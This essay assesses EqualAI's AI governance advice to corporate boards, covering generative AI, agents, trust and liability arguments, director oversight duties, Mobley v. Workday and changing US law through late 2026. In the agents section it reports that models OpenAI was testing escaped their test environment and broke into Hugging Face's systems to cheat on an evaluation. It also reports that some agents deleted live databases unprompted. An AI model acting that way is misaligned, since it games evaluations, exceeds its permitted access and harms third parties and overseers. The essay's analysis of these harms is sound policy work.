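Vogel's early concern about generative AI was that it would spread bias. In the March 2023 announcement of the impact assessment, she warned that careless use could perpetuate "unconscious bias and systemic inequalities". EqualAI said companies could apply all its existing resources on reducing bias to generative systems. That's reasonable for bias, since a chatbot that drafts job advertisements can repeat stereotypes, but those resources don't help much when a chatbot invents a refund policy.

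By October she was citing the technology's rapid advance as a reason to act at once. "If you wait a year or two, it's too late," she told Axios. The framework she was presenting covered all "complex AI systems currently being built, acquired and integrated", as Crouse reported, and did not single out generative AI. The 2026 playbook doesn't name generative AI either, but its examples include customer-service chatbots, meeting summaries and coding help, for which companies now often use generative AI.

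There is a good case for writing guidance this way. A company with an inventory, an accountable executive and a habit of testing can deal with technology that nobody had heard of when it set them up, whereas advice about the chatbots of 2023 would already look dated. But directors also need to know what to ask about, and here the playbook gives them little help:

- Made-up answers. The protocols on monitoring and reporting errors would apply, and EqualAI warns companies not to overstate how reliable their AI is. It doesn't explain that a chatbot can give a fluent, false answer to one customer after answering the same question correctly for another, so passing a test once proves less than directors might think.
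- Copyright. A policy on "applicable laws" should include it, but EqualAI's examples are privacy and anti-discrimination law. A board could follow the advice without asking what a model learned from or whether the company may use its output.
- Autonomous action. EqualAI wants companies to define the human role in decisions and to decide formally whether to deploy a system. An agent, however, may make thousands of decisions after that one.

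NIST evidently thought its general framework needed a supplement for generative AI. It released the Generative AI Profile in July 2024, according to *Governance & Regulation*, part of an online survey of AI agents. The Profile covers twelve risks, including intellectual property and "confabulation" (made-up answers). When EqualAI recommended the NIST framework to boards eighteen months later, it didn't mention the Profile.

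The omission of agents is also surprising because the playbook came out in January 2026, just after what Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, note was widely known as the "Year of Agentic AI". Vogel turned to agents in July 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. The models took thousands of actions over several days, according to Fortune (2026). In Fox Business' *AI innovation is outpacing governance, leaving companies exposed, EqualAI warns*, Vogel said that governance was "not matching that pace", and that many of the problems would arise at companies that deploy agents in health care, finance and other industries. In September she told a House panel about simulations in which ordinary uses of agents escalated into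 crises, as Revell (2026) reported in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*. These harms are much broader than the biased hiring and lending she emphasised in 2021.

Vogel's remedies have changed much less. Fox Business lists five areas that EqualAI wants companies to consider when they govern agents: knowing which AI tools they use, making people accountable, putting principles into practice, testing regularly as models change, and AI literacy. All five were already in EqualAI's general AI advice. Vogel presented this as good news, saying that "most of this is not rocket science" and that leading organisations had arrived at the same practices independently. The practices may well be right, but it is doubtful that the organisations arrived at them independently, because EqualAI wrote its framework with nine large companies and took its protocols from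 NIST.

These five areas, as Fox Business describes them, don't answer some questions that agents raise. *Governance in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, points out that many agents have broad access to a company's data and can take irreversible actions. Some have deleted live databases without being told to, according to The AI Governance Brief, a podcast that reported on Singapore's government framework for agents. Regular testing will help, but it can't restore deleted data, so a company also has to decide which systems an agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval and how to stop it quickly. Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* (2026) offers directors more specialised advice, including a chapter on boards and a checklist for judging whether an organisation is ready to use agents.

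The Hugging Face incident is also an odd example to use in advising companies that deploy AI, because the problem, as Vogel acknowledged, lay with a developer. Hugging Face could have kept a perfect inventory of its own AI and still been attacked by OpenAI's. Fortune concluded instead that public policy had overlooked how AI companies use unreleased models internally, since no existing policy on the risks of frontier models would have required anyone to disclose the break-in.

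EqualAI's emphasis on literacy may need the most revision. Nama (2026) argues in *Agentic Literacy Debt* that existing literacy frameworks assume people evaluate an AI system's output before deciding whether to act on it. Agents often act without approval at each step. A recruiter who has learned to question a ranked list of applicants can overrule the software before rejecting anyone, but if an agent can send the rejections itself, the recruiter needs to know beforehand what it is allowed to do.

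## Does EqualAI's case on trust, liability and risk hold?

EqualAI is right that companies can be liable for the AI they use, even though the US has few laws specific to AI. It is less clear that governance reduces that liability by much or earns the public's trust. Legal pressure on companies to look for unintentional bias has also weakened since EqualAI published its playbook for boards in January 2026.

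EqualAI's theory of change, or how its work is supposed to produce results, consists of two arguments, about trust and liability. The first is that a company that governs its AI well visibly takes care, so people trust it more, and it can then adopt AI faster and gain an advantage over competitors. The second is that a company with good governance finds problems early and has a record of good faith, so fewer people have reason to sue it, and it has a better defence against those who do.

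### Signals and trust

Vogel made the trust argument most clearly in her 2026 interview with Partnership on AI. She said that most consumers and business leaders don't ask for governance but do respond to signs of it, such as transparency, accountability and a plan for when things go wrong. She argued that companies that make these practices a permanent part of how they work "earn trust, and benefit accordingly". In 2024 she told Pondering AI that responsible AI also helps a company keep employees and reach more customers, and that a damaged reputation is hard to repair.

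EqualAI supported this in its 2023 framework with a survey by the technology company Cisco. According to Crouse, 60% of consumers were concerned about how organisations use AI, and 65% had lost trust in organisations because of it. More people had lost trust than were concerned, so the answers probably depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The survey only suggests that companies can lose trust through AI. Showing that governance wins trust back would require comparing companies that have it with companies that don't, or surveying one company's customers before and after it introduces governance.

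Governance also addresses only some of the reasons people distrust AI. Vogel wrote *Governing the Machine* (2025), a guide to legally and ethically sound AI, with Ray Eitel-Porter and Paul Dongha. She told Tech Brew in *This AI safety leader says it's a mistake to think of AI* (2025) that they had found nine categories of fears and risks. Regular testing and an accountable executive might reassure someone who worries about privacy or made-up answers. They would do little to reassure someone who expects to lose their job to AI, or the college students she met who avoid it because of its environmental impact. Some members of the public who spoke to her federal advisory committee asked whether there should be AI at all.

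Customers also rarely see how a company governs its AI in practice. A company can publish principles and appoint a chief AI officer without testing anything, and if customers can't tell the difference, it will earn the same trust as a company that does test, for less money. Vogel told Pondering AI that people are willing to fly and drive because they trust shared standards, such as speed limits and international aviation rules. But those standards are mostly compulsory, so passengers don't have to judge each airline's governance for themselves. In the same interview she defended regulation as a way to build trust, and her analogy supports that better than it supports voluntary governance.

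### Existing law

The liability argument has a stronger basis. *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?* (Vogel, Chertoff et al., 2024) describes how existing US law on discrimination, consumer protection, privacy, contracts and intellectual property can apply to AI. It cites a Stanford count of more than 100 AI-related US cases in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016. That is still a small number for the whole country, and because companies' use of AI also grew, an individual company's risk probably rose much less than the number of cases.

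Vogel said in Axios' *Companies carry more liability for AI than they realize* (2024) that many companies thought nobody was liable for their use of generative AI, or that only the developer was. She wanted to correct both beliefs. The first is wrong because consumer law prohibits deceptive and unfair practices, so a company that exaggerates what its AI can do may break the law even if no statute mentions AI.

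Discrimination law covers more than deliberate discrimination. Under the theory of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group unintentionally. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the traditional test, which has three stages. Take the retailer whose résumé-screening software learned from decisions that favoured men:

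1. A rejected woman would have to show that the software caused a significant statistical disparity.
2. The retailer could answer that the software served a legitimate business purpose.
3. She could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

Employment discrimination law is the area of law closest to EqualAI's original purpose. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Charlotte Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

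### Directors' duty of oversight

The playbook also warns directors about their own liability. Under the law of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, directors have a duty of oversight. They must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has systems to detect serious legal and compliance risks, and must respond to the warnings those systems produce. Shareholders can enforce this duty by suing on the company's behalf, but a rejected job applicant can't, and any damages go to the company.

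Shareholders rarely win these cases. In *Caremark*, the 1996 decision that established the modern duty, the Delaware court called the claim possibly the most difficult in corporate law to win. Shareholders have to show bad faith, for example that directors never tried to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. An honest but poor attempt usually protects directors. In 2019, however, Delaware's supreme court let a claim proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. EqualAI acknowledges that courts previously sustained claims only over systemic failures, but points out that courts have emphasised ignored red flags and delays in recent cases.

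Delaware's oversight standard is so low that it gives boards only a modest reason to govern AI well. Jessica Lewis, a WilmerHale partner quoted in the playbook, predicts that boards that review their structures and learn about AI "will meet Delaware's oversight standards". She is probably right in most cases. But a board that has done this gains little extra protection from asking whether its hiring software is fair to women. Hiring software is also less central to a retailer than food safety is to an ice-cream maker, so a court might not consider it "mission-critical".

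According to the playbook, courts look at managers' reports to the board and at the records of board meetings. The records that EqualAI recommends can therefore protect directors who acted, but they can also hurt directors if, for example, managers reported a biased tool and the board never mentioned it again.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening software discriminated against him and others. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Workday argued that it wasn't the applicants' employer, but the court let the case continue because Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains.

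That ruling supports Vogel's view that existing law applies to AI, but it complicates her advice about who is responsible. She told Pondering AI, "The user is the one who will be found liable." Mobley sued the vendor, though employers are still at risk.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed Mobley's age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued that federal age-discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken the same position. The judge allowed the claims anyway, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

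On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers' recruiters made the decisions and that each customer chooses which AI features to switch on. Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, whether they applied to the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature or to the nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

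The lawsuit against Workday has already lasted more than three years, so governance that prevented a similar suit would be worth paying for even if Workday eventually wins. But the main rulings so far have been about who can sue, whom they can sue and under which laws. They don't show whether better governance would have prevented the lawsuit or helped Workday defend itself.

Some of Workday's arguments depend on missing information. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages, and that "there is no evidence" its AI scored most of the people who joined. A company that tested its software by age and kept the results would be more likely to find and fix a problem, but it might also have to hand those results to the other side. That risk makes it harder to accept Vogel's claim, in the Partnership on AI interview, that strong governance is "the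 best defense", though it isn't a good reason to avoid testing.

### The law in late 2026

Vogel's legal warnings in 2024 relied heavily on federal agencies. She told Pondering AI that the EEOC had warned employers about AI in hiring. The agency has since deleted its guidance on the subject, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported.

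The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional, according to Knappenberger. In the office's view, employers should be liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumptively job-related. If courts agreed, the woman rejected by the retailer's software would have a much weaker case. In October, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for its review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Littler (2026) counted only about 97 substantive lawsuits of any kind filed by the agency in the year to September 2026.

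The Civil Rights Act hasn't changed, as Burrows emphasises, and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind judges, so private lawsuits can continue. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted in 2025 that federal agencies would bring fewer cases and that states and private plaintiffs would bring more. Companies still have a legal reason to test for unintentional bias, but they have less to fear from federal agencies than when Vogel gave her warnings.

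State law has changed too. According to the playbook's advice to boards, the Colorado AI Act "requires" certain risk assessments to align with the NIST framework. The act was not yet in force at the time, and never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April and the governor signed a replacement in May, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

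Colorado's original AI act would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out annual impact assessments, all close to EqualAI's advice. Its replacement drops these duties, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The privacy group EPIC called them important safety and testing requirements in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

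The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and is mostly about disclosure. If the retailer's software influenced a rejection, the retailer would have 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant could ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The retailer would have to keep records for three years, but this law would not require it to check whether the software ranked women lower.

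Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a curable violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work and assumed it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as planning to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber complained that this promise wasn't binding. Penalties can still reach $20,000 per violation, and following the new law is no defence against a discrimination claim.

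California offers a better example of law that rewards governance. Its rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Companies generally have to offer people a way to opt out or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes an exception for software that only assesses someone's ability to do a job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A company that wants to rely on the exception has a reason to test whether its software meets both conditions.

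### Activity and results

The playbook cites several surveys to show that boards are paying attention to AI. In a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors, 62% of directors said in 2025 that they set aside time for full-board discussions of AI, up from 28% in 2023. Only 23% of boards had audited where their company used AI. The playbook also reports that 36% of boards had adopted an AI governance framework and 6% had set metrics for management's reports on AI. If those two figures describe the same boards, at least five in six boards with a framework had no such metrics.

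EqualAI reasonably uses these numbers to argue that boards have more to do, but the numbers measure what boards discuss and adopt, not whether governance prevents unfair rejections. Better evidence would compare error rates, complaints or differences between groups before and after a company adopted EqualAI's practices. The playbook describes EqualAI's governance models as "tested across industries" but gives no such comparisons.

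Partnership on AI asked Vogel for a real example of an organisation that had benefited. She described a company that, before using AI widely, named an owner for each AI system and decided how staff should escalate problems. When a competitor had a high-profile incident, the company could respond quickly and confidently to its board, investors and regulators. Vogel didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story. Even if the story is accurate, the benefit she described was being able to reassure people about another company's incident. The company's own AI may also have harmed fewer people, but Vogel didn't say so.

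### Voluntary governance and the people affected

A company can use governance to protect itself without doing much for the people its AI affects. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, made a similar criticism of voluntary commitments in CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026). After a ChatGPT user killed eight people in British Columbia, OpenAI promised to change when it reports users to the police. Machado pointed out that OpenAI could change its threshold again, and that no independent body could review its decisions or penalise it for breaking the promise. OpenAI had counted more than 200 referrals to police in three months, but he said people could learn little from the figure about the threats it missed or the users it wrongly flagged.

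Much of Machado's criticism applies to EqualAI, though he didn't mention it. A company that follows the playbook sets its own acceptable level of risk, and EqualAI doesn't penalise companies that ignore what they find. Member companies pay for most of EqualAI's work, so it has little incentive to add penalties.

Vogel's best reply is that companies act sooner when they see that doing so serves their interests. She told Tech Brew that building a governance system often takes 18 months to two years, so a company that waits for new laws or court rulings will be too late. In Colorado, for example, the legislature passed the original act in 2024. A company that waited for it to take effect would have done nothing for two years and then found that the main duties had disappeared, while one that followed EqualAI's advice might at least have found some biased software. Vogel has supported regulation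 as well as voluntary action.

Her reply is convincing about timing, but it holds only where the company's interests match those of the people affected. They match fairly well when a chatbot gives customers wrong answers, because customers notice and complain. They match less well in hiring, where an applicant who receives a standard rejection usually doesn't know whether software ranked her, let alone whether it ranked women lower, so she is unlikely to sue or warn anyone. Colorado's new notices could help, even though the law no longer requires companies to look for bias. Applicants who learn that software influenced their rejection will have a reason to ask questions, and employers will have a stronger reason to be able to answer them.
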